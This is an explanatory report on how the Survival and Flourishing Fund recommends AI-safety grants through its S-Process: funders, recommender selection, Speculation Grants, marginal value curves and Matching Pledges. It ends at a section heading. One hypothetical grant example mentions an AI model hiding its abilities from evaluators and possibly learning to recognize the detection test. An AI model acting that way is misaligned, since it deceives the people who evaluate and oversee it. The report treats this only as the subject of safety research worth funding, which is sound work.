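# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process and Theory-of-Impact Review

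## The Fund, its funders and two ways to judge a grant

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises a few wealthy donors on where to give their money. Most of that money goes to AI safety, which here means research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe. SFF started in 2019, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and a founding engineer of Skype, has been its main funder from the beginning.

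SFF makes most of its recommendations through the S-Process, short for "simulation process". For each round, it appoints several recommenders, who read the applications and draw a curve for each applicant showing how much the next dollar would be worth, given what the applicant has already received. The donor, whom SFF calls the "Funder", states how much they trust each recommender. An algorithm turns the curves and trust levels into grant amounts, so the recommenders don't have to reach a consensus. Many grantmakers instead ask an applicant how its activities will bring about the result they want, and judge whether the answer is believable.

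### An adviser on other people's giving

SFF describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects applications, organizes their evaluation and publishes recommendations, and the donors make the grants. An endowed foundation would hold the assets and pay out in its own name. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) therefore warns that some recommendations may never become grants, because Tallinn may find them too difficult or too slow to complete. SFF also appeals to donors it has no arrangement with. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists where more money could go once Tallinn's has run out.

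The published grant list has separate columns for the donor, the organization and the charity that receives the money. The organization and the charity often differ. For example, AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, gets its grants through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An individual researcher without a host charity cannot get a recommendation.

SFF started with about $2 million, given in 2019 by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports work on threats to humanity's survival. BERI had received that money from Tallinn. SFF has a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, meaning an account at a public charity from which the account holder recommends gifts. That account paid for the 2019 rounds, including grants of $280,000 to the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and $260,000 to the discussion site LessWrong. In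 the first half of 2020, Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb gave alongside SFF's account, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H1 S-process recommendations announcement*.

By 2021 all the money came from outside donors, mostly Tallinn. McCaleb's grants in the first half of that year came to $243,000 out of $9.76 million. In the second half, the Casey and Family Foundation gave $500,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong. In the main rounds of 2024 and 2025 Tallinn was the only funder.

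Andrew Critch, a mathematician who does AI research at UC Berkeley, co-founded BERI, set up SFF with Tallinn's support and helped develop the S-Process. He and the software engineer Eric Rogstad are SFF's advisers. The circle is small, and Tallinn's grants in the first half of 2021 included $898,000 for Critch's own work at Berkeley.

A separate company, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), does much of the practical work. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, oversees the evaluation software and the operations behind the rounds. In *Job openings*, SFC names three users of the software besides SFF: Tallinn, the philanthropist Blake Borgeson and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. The institute had earlier received $130,000 from SFF's account in the third quarter of 2019 and several grants in 2020.

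Some grants bypass the S-Process. In 2024 SFF set up a committee that makes grants without taking applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* lists the members as Tallinn, Critch, Rogstad and two to five anonymous voters. They approach groups themselves, sometimes with a project they would like someone to take on, and SFC processes the grants. Tallinn can also make grants on his own, and the total that the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced for the second half of 2023 included one he had made to MIT.

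### How much money

SFF put its giving through 2025 at about $152 million. The yearly figures behind that total come from a February 2026 copy of SFF's home page in Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund*. Because that copy is second-hand, the table compares its figures with those in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, which lists what SFF gave in each round up to 2024. The 2025 round is added from that year's announcement.

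| Year | SFF's yearly total ($ million) | Sum of announced rounds ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 2.0 (fourth quarter only) |
| 2020 | 5 | 5.4 |
| 2021 | 20 | 19.4 |
| 2022 | 16 | 18.1 |
| 2023 | 33 | 42.3 |
| 2024 | 41 | 24.0 |
| 2025 | 35 | 34.9 |
| All years | 152 | 146 |

The grand total looks about right, but some of the yearly totals don't match the sums of the rounds. The gap in 2023 is probably because SFF's announcement for the second half of that year included, at Tallinn's request, $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate program. Without that money, the rounds come to $32.7 million. For 2024, the yearly total is $17 million higher than the rounds. Grants from the Initiative Committee, which started that year, may account for part of the difference, but that is a guess. For 2022, the yearly total is about $2 million lower than the rounds, for no obvious reason.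 When quoting a figure for one year, it is probably best to use the round announcements and say which rounds the figure covers.

SFF has also underestimated its grant totals in these announcements for years, which may matter more to applicants. It expected to distribute $10 million in the first half of 2023 and distributed $21 million. It expected $5–15 million in the main round of 2024 and reached $19.86 million, then expected $10–20 million in 2025 and reached $34.92 million. For the 2026 Main Round it estimated $14–28 million, and the total was $63.64 million.

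That last jump is due in good part to a new funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The larger funders in this field are chiefly Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and its adviser, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy). SFF is important partly because it funds kinds of work that Good Ventures has stopped paying for, but in 2026 Moskovitz himself became a source of SFF grants. SFF's published list gives two amounts for most organizations in that round. If the first is Tallinn's and the second Moskovitz's, as the order of their names suggests, the entries add up to roughly $34 million from Tallinn, including money he will pay only if recipients raise outside donations, and $29 million from Moskovitz.

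So Moskovitz's part of one SFF round was nearly as large as the whole 2025 round. SFF names him personally as the source, rather than Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, so the $29 million is little guide to how much the larger funders give to AI safety in total. Because of his contribution, "Tallinn's money" is a poor description of SFF's grants from 2026 on.

### What Tallinn wants, and how far it binds anyone

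Tallinn publishes his philanthropic priorities on his website, and SFF points applicants to them. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021) already passed on his statement of the areas he was "more interested in funding". For the 2026 round, SFF presented his priorities as "guidance". SFF says on its home page that assessors are free to support applications outside the priority areas and sometimes will.

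*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts about $29 million of that year's $34.33 million in recommendations under AI and about $2.5 million under biosecurity, which is protection against pandemics and engineered pathogens. The rest went to other areas, including fertility, longevity, forecasting and mathematics research. The 2026 list includes two grants that would have been hard to justify if recommenders had read the priorities as a strict filter for AI safety. Tallinn gave $295,000 to the Institute for Family Studies, and he and Moskovitz together gave $46,000 to a project called The Inside Story of Leverage Research 1.0.

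There are more direct ways to support a particular subject than hinting to the recommenders. SFF can open a separate round, as it did in 2024 for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", a scheme for building safeguards into AI hardware. That round came to $4.1 million. SFF can also add a track, which is a group of recommenders within a round who have their own expected budget. Since at least 2025, the Main Track has run alongside a Freedom Track, concerned with concentrations of authority, and a Fairness Track, concerned with people whom AI might leave behind. For 2026, SFF also announced rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, all funded by Tallinn and meant to reach work that earlier rounds may have overlooked. SFC is also offering a prize of $5–20 million, at least $5 million of it from Tallinn, to whoever initiates safety inspections between leading AI companies.

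The priorities don't formally bind recommenders, who can back things Tallinn would never have thought of, but he has other ways to get what he wants from a round. SFF and its funders draw up the list of candidate recommenders together. As a funder, he then sets how much weight each recommender's judgment gets, and in 2025 he could still adjust the amounts at the end. How much these powers matter depends on how heavily he uses them, which is hard to tell from a table of final grants.

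### The same applicant under two methods

A theory of impact, often called a theory of change, is an applicant's explanation of the steps by which its activities will lead to the outcome the funder wants. In a theory-of-impact review, the funder decides on a grant by judging whether those steps are plausible and important. Some funders do this formally with a scoring sheet, while others read the proposal and argue about it.

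Suppose four researchers apply for $400,000 to build a test that detects when an AI model is hiding its abilities from its evaluators. Their theory of impact might be that they build the test, AI companies and government institutes run it on new models before release, and developers hold back and fix any model that fails, so fewer dangerous models reach the public.

A reviewer checks this theory step by step. Can these four people build such a test, and would it still work on a model that had learned to recognize it? Why would a company run a test that might delay its own product, and has anyone at a company said they would? If a model did fail, would the developer really hold it back? The reviewer also has to decide whether hidden abilities are dangerous enough to justify the effort if everything else goes to plan. The weakest step could easily be unrelated to the quality of the research,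 since on this theory a good test that nobody adopts achieves very little. The reviewer ends with an opinion of the plan, given as a yes, a no or a score, and may then base the size of the grant on the applicant's budget, perhaps with a cut.

An S-Process recommender considering the same four researchers has to estimate how much each additional dollar would be worth to them, on a scale that lets her compare them with the other applicants in the round. Perhaps the first $150,000 would keep two of them in their jobs, and she thinks few applicants could use that money better. The next $150,000 would pay for the other two and some computing time, and she values each of those dollars about half as much. Beyond $300,000 she would rather fund other applicants, so her curve drops close to zero, whatever the budget in the proposal. If she hears that another donor has just given the group $200,000,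 she redraws the curve lower, because that money covers the most urgent costs. She may have worked through the whole chain of causes to reach these values, but she may also be relying on her high opinion of one of the four, whom she has worked with.

A second recommender can think the project hopeless and draw a flat line at zero. The group may still get money because of the first recommender's curve, if the funder trusts her enough. In its *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement* (2021), SFF said the recommendations favored projects that excited at least one recommender over projects that all of them agreed on.

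The two methods are closer than the example makes them look. SFF also wants to see a plan. An organization that submits several applications must give each one a distinct team, budget and "plan for impact", so the recommender has something like a theory of impact to use if she wants to. A theory-of-impact reviewer, in turn, can hardly avoid thinking about how much money is enough. But the SFF recommender has to submit a curve, and the algorithm works from that curve, so the plan for impact affects the grant only as much as she lets it affect the curve she draws.

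## Choosing recommenders and admitting applications

SFF and its funders settle much of an S-Process round's outcome before evaluation begins, when they divide up the round, invite recommenders and decide which applications to show them. For example, if no recommender sees any value in campaigning for a pause in AI development, such a campaign will receive no money under their curves, however good its application.

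### Tracks and theme rounds in 2026

The table shows how the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned the 2026 Main Round and its three theme rounds, which are separate rounds on particular subjects. The last column gives the final day an applicant could receive a Speculation Grant, a fast early grant that applicants normally need to enter a round.

| Round or track | Recommenders | Estimated money ($ million) | Applications due | Last day for a Speculation Grant |
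|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | 10–20 | April 22 | May 6 |
| Freedom Track | 3 | 2–4 | April 22 | May 6 |
| Fairness Track | 3 | 2–4 | April 22 | May 6 |
| Climate change | separate group | 2–4 | June 10 | June 24 |
| Animal welfare | separate group | 2–4 | June 24 | July 8 |
| Human self-enhancement | separate group | 2–4 | July 8 | July 22 |

Applicants fill in the same form for all three tracks. They can flag an application for the Freedom or Fairness recommenders, but all twelve recommenders can evaluate every admitted application. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026), SFF created the Freedom and Fairness tracks in 2024 and gave them recommenders who concentrate on those values. The two tracks are meant to protect concerns that a general panel might neglect.

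In practice the protection is loose. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz served on the first Freedom Track and described the experience in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024). When he asked how much weight to give freedom, he was told to give it some, but not to the exclusion of other things. He moved the few applications that made a strong case on freedom up his ranking and otherwise funded whatever he thought best. In 2025 the Freedom Track's recommenders directed $13.99 million, more than all the applications flagged for freedom received in total. So a track mostly reserves seats and money for particular people, who may not spend the money on the track's subject. It can also limit whom they can consult. Mowshowitz could compare notes with only two other recommenders on well over 100 applications, which made it hard to divide the work.

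The theme rounds are more strictly separated. SFF picks recommenders with a background in the subject, only they read the applications, and each application can enter only one theme round. An animal welfare group therefore doesn't have to compete with AI safety groups for the same money. But SFF has no specialized Speculators (the people who approve Speculation Grants), so the same pool screens applications on every theme. Speculators can also send an application to a theme round when the applicant didn't ask for one. This may help a project that would do badly in the Main Round, but a mistake would leave it with recommenders chosen for a different subject.

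### Picking the recommenders

In the second half of 2021, Tallinn listed people he thought would make good recommenders, with some input from the other funders, and asked whether they wanted to take part. He then chose the final group using several rules of thumb and some randomness. He wanted a variety of perspectives and a mix of new and returning people. The randomness presumably made it harder to lobby for a seat and less likely that Tallinn would end up with only people he already agreed with. SFF's account of the 2026 round doesn't mention randomness, so it is unclear whether SFF still uses it.

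It is hard to get a varied group of recommenders when one person writes the list. One of the 2021 recommenders complained that the group still reasoned mostly in the terms of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. Most of that round's money went to organizations with explicit ties to the movement.

SFF brings in new recommenders every year so that people with different viewpoints evaluate applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) gives this as a reason for unsuccessful applicants to reapply. Rotation also prevents one person's dislike of an organization from excluding it permanently. Turnover in the Main Track looks high. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd and Deger Turan as Main Track recommenders, and none of them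 is among the four SFF named for that track in 2025. But recommenders can keep their names private, as six of the twelve did in 2024 and three did in 2025, so these three could be among the anonymous ones.

The special tracks have changed less. Mowshowitz and Nell Watson served on the Freedom Track in both years, so it kept at least two of its three members, and Irene Solaiman returned to the Fairness Track. Some people also come back after a gap. Alexander announced in *Open Thread 428* (2026) that he would help evaluate that year's applications, and Mowshowitz (2026) said in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he had been part of SFF four times. An applicant who reapplies can expect some new readers, but perhaps fewer in the Freedom Track, which had a lot of money to direct in 2025.

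Rotating recommenders leaves the group less experienced. A Main Track recommender from the 2026 round argued in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that several of the others were "predictably bad choices". According to this critic, most had never done the job before and got little training, and nobody was responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next. The funder can in theory prevent a few bad recommenders from doing harm by giving them little or no money to direct, but only if it can tell who they are. Doing so also can't supply a viewpoint that the round lacks. The critic thought the choice of recommenders mattered in practice, and I see no good reason to doubt it.

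### How a Speculation Grant works

SFF's application form is also a request for a Speculation Grant. The request goes to about 40 Speculators, chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser, and any one of them can approve it. According to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025), a Speculator typically has a budget of $400,000, and the budgets total about $20 million, up from $4 million at the start. The money belongs to Tallinn, and Speculators never hold any of it. Each budget is a spreadsheet entry that SFF uses to decide how far to follow that Speculator's suggestions.

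A Speculator can approve a request within a week, or wait until two weeks after the round's deadline to see who else has applied. SFF then subtracts the Speculation Grant from the round's recommendation, so an applicant with a grant of $Y and a recommendation of $Z receives a further max(0, Z − Y). In 2025 The Future Society had a Speculation Grant of $10,000 and a recommendation of $336,000, so it was due another $326,000. The Center for AI Safety had already been awarded $433,911 when the round recommended $289,000, so it kept the larger sum and received nothing more.

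The Survival and Flourishing Fund put the total of such excesses in 2025 at $0.59 million. Seven organizations on its published list account for all of it. The figure therefore seems to leave out Speculation Grants to applicants that received no funding recommendation in the round, so it probably understates how much the Speculators spent on projects that the recommenders valued less.

Speculators get their budgets back according to how the recommenders rate their choices. SFF's own example has a Speculator called Alice, who starts with $200,000 and approves $50,000 for a made-up Beta Institute, which leaves her with $150,000. After the next round, the software works out what that $50,000 was worth on the recommenders' curves, counting the most valuable dollar that Tallinn gave in the round as worth $1. Suppose the answer is $33,000. Tallinn also chooses a total sum for refilling all the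 Speculators' budgets, and SFF divides it in proportion to these values:

refill for one grant = total refill × (value of that grant ÷ value of all the Speculation Grants)

If the total refill is three times the combined value of the grants, Alice gets 3 × $33,000 = $99,000 and ends up with $249,000. If Alice is also a recommender, SFF removes her curves from the calculation, so she can't reward herself.

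This gives someone outside the round a reason to choose carefully, and it moves influence toward Speculators with a good record. But that record measures agreement with the next group of recommenders, not whether the Beta Institute achieved anything. Alice can still back a project she expects the recommenders to dislike, but she will have less to give next time. The formula also seems to favor small grants, since each additional dollar to an organization is worth less than the one before.

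### Getting into the round

Speculation Grants began as a way to help applicants who couldn't wait for a round to finish, but they are now also the usual way to get an application considered in a round. In 2024 an applicant needed at least $10,000 from Speculators to be sure of consideration, and seven of the organizations on the 2025 list had received exactly that amount. Speculators may well have made some of these grants mainly to get the applicants into the round. Applicants don't need to have an urgent need for money, because the form's question about urgency is optional.

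The requirement keeps weak applications from taking up recommenders' limited time. Mowshowitz, who is also a Speculator, called it a strong quality filter. It is fairly generous in that an applicant needs only one supporter among 40 people, but those people have overlapping social circles. Of the nine recommenders SFF named in 2025, five were also on its public list of Speculators. An outsider whose work means little to this group can fail before the round starts, and SFF gives no feedback to applicants it doesn't fund.

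SFF says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. This figure leaves out nearly everyone the Speculators turned down, so it doesn't show an applicant's chance of approval. Suppose recommenders evaluate 200 applications, of which 192 (96%) have Speculation Grants. If 250 groups had applied, the Speculators would have approved 77% of them, but if 1,000 had applied, they would have approved only 19%.

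The overall approval rate is unknown without the total number of applicants. According to SFC's reply to *SFF is very suboptimal*, about 120 proposals reached the recommenders in 2025 and about 200 in 2026. The 2025 list has 88 recommendations, so roughly three-quarters of the proposals admitted that year were recommended for funding. For many applicants, getting admitted by the Speculators may be harder than getting a recommendation afterward.

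A recommender can admit an application that has no Speculation Grant by "whitelisting" it, as long as it arrived on time for that round, though SFF says this is rare. Six of the 88 recommendations in 2025 show no Speculation Grant, including one of $600,000 for the Civic AI Security Program, and whitelisting probably explains at least some of them. The exception allows recommenders to consider a good project that all the Speculators missed. It is less helpful to a group that nobody knows, because recommenders don't have to evaluate applications without a Speculation Grant.

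Recommenders can also invite applications. Shapira (2026) told his audience in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* that he was a Main Track recommender and urged them to apply. Such invitations bring in people who would otherwise never have heard of SFF, though they probably already follow a recommender.

Some applicants are ineligible regardless of the quality of their work. SFF can recommend grants to charities in most countries, but not in those the United States treats as adversaries. Companies normally have to be in the US, the UK, Canada or Australia. In 2026 SFF also tried to limit the share of money going to advocacy, but the 2026 critic found the rules confusing.

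### Conflicts of interest

Once recommenders can see the list of applicants, they have to declare any conflicts of interest. In the 2021 round, they did this before the first meeting, then voted on the conflicts together at that meeting. They voted again if a new conflict came up later. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the organization but couldn't direct money to it or take part in the rest of the discussion.

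The rule stops recommenders from funding their own employers. It hurts the applicant less than it would in a committee that needed a majority, because any other recommender can still fund the organization. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were both on the Main Track in 2025. The institute was recommended for $1.607 million, with $1.561 million from the Freedom Track and only $46,000 from the Main Track. SFF didn't say in its announcement who stepped aside, but the rule could easily produce a split like this.

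It is weaker against friendship and returned favors. Recommenders have to declare a conflict before the others can vote on it, and the voters often have similar ties of their own. If they voted very strictly, hardly anyone who knew the field well could judge it. SFF's public description of Speculation Grants has no comparable rule for a Speculator who wants to approve a grant to a friend's project, although its separate instructions to Speculators may contain one.

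## Drawing a marginal value curve for each applicant

Once the recommenders have dealt with conflicts of interest, each one draws a marginal value curve for every proposal she evaluates and writes a note on it that the others can read. In 2026 each recommender had to form an opinion on at least 50 of about 200 proposals and skim the rest, according to SFC's reply to *SFF is very suboptimal*.

### How to read a curve

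Write v(x) for the value of the next dollar to an applicant that has already received x dollars. One simple curve is a straight line that falls to zero:

v(x) = a × (1 − x/c) while x is below c, and v(x) = 0 from there on

The starting height, a, is the value of the first dollar, so it depends on how good the applicant's best use of money is. The slope shows how quickly the remaining uses get worse. The curve reaches zero at c, where the recommender sees no benefit in giving this applicant another dollar. If a is 10 points and c is $400,000, the value of the next dollar falls by one point for every $40,000 the applicant receives.

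The grant a recommender wants to make is usually well below c, because at some point before c her next dollar would do more good elsewhere.

The points have meaning only within her own set of curves, so she could double all of them without changing her priorities. But she has to use one scale for every applicant. If she gives 6 points to the first dollar for a biosecurity lab and 8 points to the 200,000th dollar for an AI policy group, she should prefer giving the policy group its 200,000th dollar to giving the lab its first. Oliver Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) asks evaluators for much the same information, but as an order in which to fund projects. An evaluator might fund project Alpha until another dollar there does only as much good as a dollar for project Beta, then fund both until another dollar for either does only as much good as a dollar for Gamma. Habryka developed the S-Process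 with Critch and Tallinn, and Lightcone Commons is his new funding platform based on it.

The total value of a grant is the area under the curve up to the size of the grant. For the straight line, a grant of X dollars (up to c) has a total value of

V(X) = aX − aX²/(2c)

If a is 10 and c is $400,000, a grant of $200,000 is worth 1.5 million points and a grant of $400,000 is worth 2 million, so the first half of the money provides three-quarters of the value. A recommender who thinks this is wrong for a particular applicant should draw a curve with a different shape.

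If a reviewer gives one applicant 9 out of 10 and another 6, the first should presumably get money first, but the scores don't show whether it should get $100,000 or $1 million before the other gets anything. A single recommended amount for each applicant settles that for only one budget. Suppose a recommender wants to give two groups $300,000 each, then finds that she can direct only half as much as she expected. She may want to cut one group much more than the other, but the two equal amounts don't show which. This comes up in practice because SFF and its funders settle the total budget and each recommender's share only at the very end of the round.

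In 2021, recommenders also drew a curve for "hold", an imaginary organization that represented saving money for a later round. Without it, a recommender with plenty of money would have had reason to keep funding anything valued even slightly above zero.

### A small organization with other donors

A hypothetical group keeps a public database of AI accidents. It needs $80,000 a year for its only editor and its servers. With another $200,000 it could investigate accidents itself, starting with the most serious. The editor doesn't want to run anything bigger, so the group has no use for more than $280,000.

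A recommender might value each of the first 80,000 dollars at 10 points, because without that money the database closes. Her curve then drops to 5 points and falls in a straight line to zero at $280,000. The essential $80,000 is worth 800,000 points, and the $200,000 expansion is worth 500,000. So the first 29% of the money produces 62% of the value, and a half-funded group would still be a good result.

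Suppose another donor may give the group $80,000. If the recommender is sure of that grant, she should draw her curve as if the group had already received it, so her first dollar pays for the expansion. If she thinks the chance is 50%, and the donor's decision doesn't depend on SFF's, she can average the curves with and without the grant. The table gives the value of the next dollar in points.

| Already received from SFF's round | No other grant | $80,000 certain from another donor | 50% chance of $80,000 |
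|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| $40,000 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| $80,000 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| $180,000 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| $280,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The curve is harder to draw when the other donor reacts to SFF. If Good Ventures would fill whatever gap remained in an applicant's budget, a dollar from SFF would free a dollar for Good Ventures to spend elsewhere without giving the applicant any more money. The recommender would then have to estimate the value of that other spending. The 2026 critic thought recommenders paid too little attention to this. He said Good Ventures is often happy for other AI safety donors to skip the organizations it fully funds and support good projects it won't fund.

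SFF has sometimes included another program's grants in its calculation. In the second half of 2023, Tallinn was the largest funder of both SFF's round and Lightspeed Grants, and many groups applied to both. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) therefore entered the Lightspeed amounts before deciding its own, to avoid accidentally overfunding anyone. A large Lightspeed grant didn't rule out more money from SFF. FAR AI, a research nonprofit, was listed for about $473,000 from Lightspeed, and SFF still recommended $404,000 for it.

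A recommender shouldn't lower her curve because of a Speculation Grant, since SFF already subtracts it from the recommendation.

### Curves that misstate a recommender's view

Some mistakes come from the curve shapes the software offers. In 2021 it had three settings for each applicant: the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money stopped being useful, and how much the line between those points bent. The default was a straight line, which favored applicants who claimed they could spend a lot.

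Suppose an organization could use $200,000 well but has no plans beyond that, and the recommender's money runs out when her next dollar is worth half as much as this organization's first. A straight line that reaches zero at $200,000 would give the organization only $100,000. To give it the full $200,000, she would have to put the zero at $400,000, even though she doesn't believe it could use that much. She could also bend the line so that it stayed high and then dropped sharply, but then she would be choosing the grant first and inventing a curve to produce it.

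SFF planned to let recommenders draw any curve that only falls. That would remove most of this problem, though a recommender in a hurry may still accept the shape she is given. It wouldn't help with a project that needs $150,000 to start. The first $50,000 is useless to that project without the rest, so its true curve should start low and then rise.

*SFF is very suboptimal* describes a mistake from the 2026 round, when a smart and experienced recommender initially drew curves that gave every applicant zero marginal value by $1.7 million. Taken literally, the curves meant that no organization in the round, however good or large, could do anything useful with more money than that. The critic objected, and the recommender changed the curves so that some applicants could still use more.

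A fellow recommender from the round replied that they might be the person he meant. They thought the figure "made more sense in context" but didn't explain the context. They still endorsed the critic's post as a whole. Perhaps the recommender didn't expect any grant to get that large and so didn't bother with that part of the curve. That would have been fairly reasonable a year earlier. Of the 88 recommendations in 2025, only the $2.035 million for the AI Futures Project was above $1.7 million.

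But a zero point can also affect much smaller grants, because the curve has to fall to zero by that point. On a straight line that reaches zero at $1.7 million, the dollar after the first million is worth 41% as much as the first dollar. If the line reaches zero at $5 million, that dollar is worth 80% as much. The 2026 round was also far larger than the one before, so a low zero point was more likely to matter. The episode is good evidence that an experienced person can enter curves they don't fully endorse, but weaker evidence about how often this happens. The critic did say that he knew of several cases and that most were harder to spot.

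Comparing different causes is probably harder than choosing a ceiling. Tallinn has funded legal rights for rivers and longevity research as well as AI safety, and a recommender has to value them all on one scale. Mowshowitz complained that in 2026 the value of a dollar had to reflect many conflicting considerations. He saw no way to avoid this without making the process even more complicated.

In 2021 recommenders seem to have handled the difficulty by ranking applicants and spacing the numbers fairly evenly. Anyone who takes expected impact seriously should probably think some applicants are ten or a hundred times better than others, but nobody entered differences that large. Understating the differences spreads money more widely than a recommender intends. Suppose she believes the first dollar to organization A is worth 100 times the first dollar to B, and A's curve is a straight line to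 zero at $1 million. She should give A $990,000 before B gets anything. If she enters a ratio of 2 to 1 because 100 to 1 looks silly, B starts receiving money once A has $500,000.

Recommenders can also neglect an applicant's cash reserves. Suppose two groups do equally good work and each spend $600,000 a year, but one has enough cash for two months and the other for eighteen. The next dollar may keep someone employed at the first group but sit in the bank for a year and a half at the second. A recommender who looks only at budgets and quality of work will draw the same curve for both. She should treat part of the second group's reserves like a grant it has already received, but not all of them, because many projects need at least a year's funding before they can start or expand.

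The critic blamed the software for not making reserves obvious and SFF for not training recommenders to look for them. This claim is based on past rounds, his guesses about 2026 and his reasoning about how the process works, so it is less well supported than the $1.7 million case.

### Changing the curves through discussion

The recommenders revise their curves as the process goes on. According to *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, they and the funders work together in the app over a series of meetings. The app simulates the grants that the current curves would produce, so everyone can see roughly which disagreements affect the grant amounts.

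Recommenders choose what to discuss by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many topics as they like. After discussing the most popular ones, they update their curves and the app runs the simulation again. This continues until the end of the last meeting, when the curves become final. In 2021 the software also suggested topics by showing where the recommenders disagreed most.

Recommenders don't have to move toward the group's view, but some do. In 2021, several organizations that at least one recommender had initially wanted to fund received nothing after others argued that they were harmful. Another applicant probably received much less than it otherwise would have, because recommenders thought it had based its claims of impact on a bad calculation and hadn't corrected it. The applicant later denied having made a mistake. A recommender's final curve may therefore reflect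 a good deal of other people's judgment.

If a recommender learns that an applicant's lead researcher is leaving, she should lower the applicant's curve. She may also be tempted to lower it when the simulation shows that a colleague will fund the applicant anyway, so that her own share goes elsewhere. That is a bad reason, because her opinion of the work hasn't changed. In 2021 the recommenders apparently tried hard not to do this. The app can't easily distinguish these two kinds of revision, so the process depends on the recommenders' restraint.

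Discussion also can't catch errors in the curves for applicants that nobody discusses. Mowshowitz said that he couldn't keep track of over 200 applications, even with extensive notes. A colleague can fairly easily notice a ceiling that applies to every applicant, but a curve that is somewhat too steep for one small group will probably go uncorrected through the end of the round, and the group may receive less money as a result.

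### How Matching Pledges raise a curve

Since 2025, SFF's algorithm has also adjusted the curves that recommenders draw for applicants who ask for a Matching Pledge, a grant that the funder pays only as the recipient raises outside donations. The 2025 recommendations included $9.71 million in pledges, about 28% of the total. The pledge amount includes $0.88 million that applicants had already been awarded as Speculation Grants. For some organizations, most of the recommendation was a pledge, including $1.392 million of the $1.607 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

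The applicant chooses the matching ratio for its pledge. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave 0.5x, 1x and 3x as examples in 2025. At 3x, the funder pays three dollars for every dollar the applicant raises. The applicant also says how much it wants as a standard grant first and how much it hopes to raise. In SFF's example, the Beta Institute asks for $35,000 as a standard grant and wants to raise $50,000 at 2x, which limits its pledge to $100,000. If the round recommends $100,000, the institute gets $35,000 as a standard grant and $65,000 as a pledge. If the round recommends $250,000, the pledge reaches its $100,000 limit and the other $150,000 is a standard grant.

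Applicants who opt in get a higher evaluation, because their grants are supposed to bring in other people's money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* outlines the calculation. The algorithm first works out what every organization would receive without matching and what that money is worth on the recommenders' curves. It then works out the expected value again with the outside donations included, allowing for the share of the pledge that the organization will probably claim. The comparison gives a "leverage multiplier":

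leverage multiplier = expected value with outside donations ÷ value of the grant alone

The algorithm multiplies each recommender's curve for the organization by this number and then recalculates the grants with the higher curves. An organization without a pledge has a multiplier of 1.

The table shows the size of the effect for a hypothetical applicant with a straight-line curve that reaches zero at $400,000. The applicant would get $100,000 without matching, wants all of it as a pledge and claims the full amount. The table values the outside donations on the same curve, which seems to be what SFF intends.

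| Matching ratio | Outside donations needed | Applicant's total | Leverage multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5x | $200,000 | $300,000 | 2.14 |
| 1x | $100,000 | $200,000 | 1.71 |
| 3x | $33,000 | $133,000 | 1.27 |

At 1x, a first dollar that the recommender valued at 6 points would count as about 10, which would put this applicant ahead of one she had rated at 8. A lower ratio gives a bigger boost, but the applicant has to raise more to collect the pledge. The boost also depends heavily on the expected share of the pledge that the applicant will claim. If it claims only half of the 1x pledge, it gets $50,000 from the funder and $50,000 from other donors. That is the same $100,000 it would have had from a standard grant, so on this simple model the boost disappears.

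The boost makes sense only if the pledge causes the outside donations, which SFF's rules don't require. A gift counts if the money arrives after SFF announces the pledge, even if the donor had already planned it or doesn't know about the pledge. One applicant who had received a pledge commented on *Lightcone Commons* that much of the matching doesn't bring in new money. A recommender who expects a donation to arrive anyway should lower her curve, as she would for any other donor's grant, but the matching calculation can use the same donation to raise it.

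SFF doesn't count money that comes directly or indirectly from a round's own funders toward unlocking a pledge. If it kept that rule in 2026, when Moskovitz was a funder, grants from Good Ventures presumably wouldn't count. That would make pledges harder to claim for groups that depend on Good Ventures, but it would also prevent Moskovitz from matching his own money.

By 2026 recommenders had their own settings for matching pledges. The critic thought several of his colleagues, perhaps all, had ended up with curves for these pledges that didn't reflect their views. He expected that some had kept the default settings, which might be wrong in the same direction for many applicants. SFF had explained the details only at the very end of the process, leaving little time to check. He was guessing about what his colleagues had entered, but the guess is plausible, since a recommender would have to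 understand the multiplier to notice that it was wrong. Habryka's platform drops the special calculation and leaves evaluators to judge whether a pledge makes a grant more worthwhile.

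## Turning the curves into grants

The recommenders' curves become final at the end of the last meeting, and SFF's software turns them into grant amounts. SFF briefly described the calculation in its announcement for the second half of 2023. The recommenders take turns, and at each turn some money goes to the applicant ranked highest by that recommender's curves. Mowshowitz says the core process has stayed the same since 2021, apart from an added preliminary evaluation, so details known from that year probably still apply.

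### Taking turns

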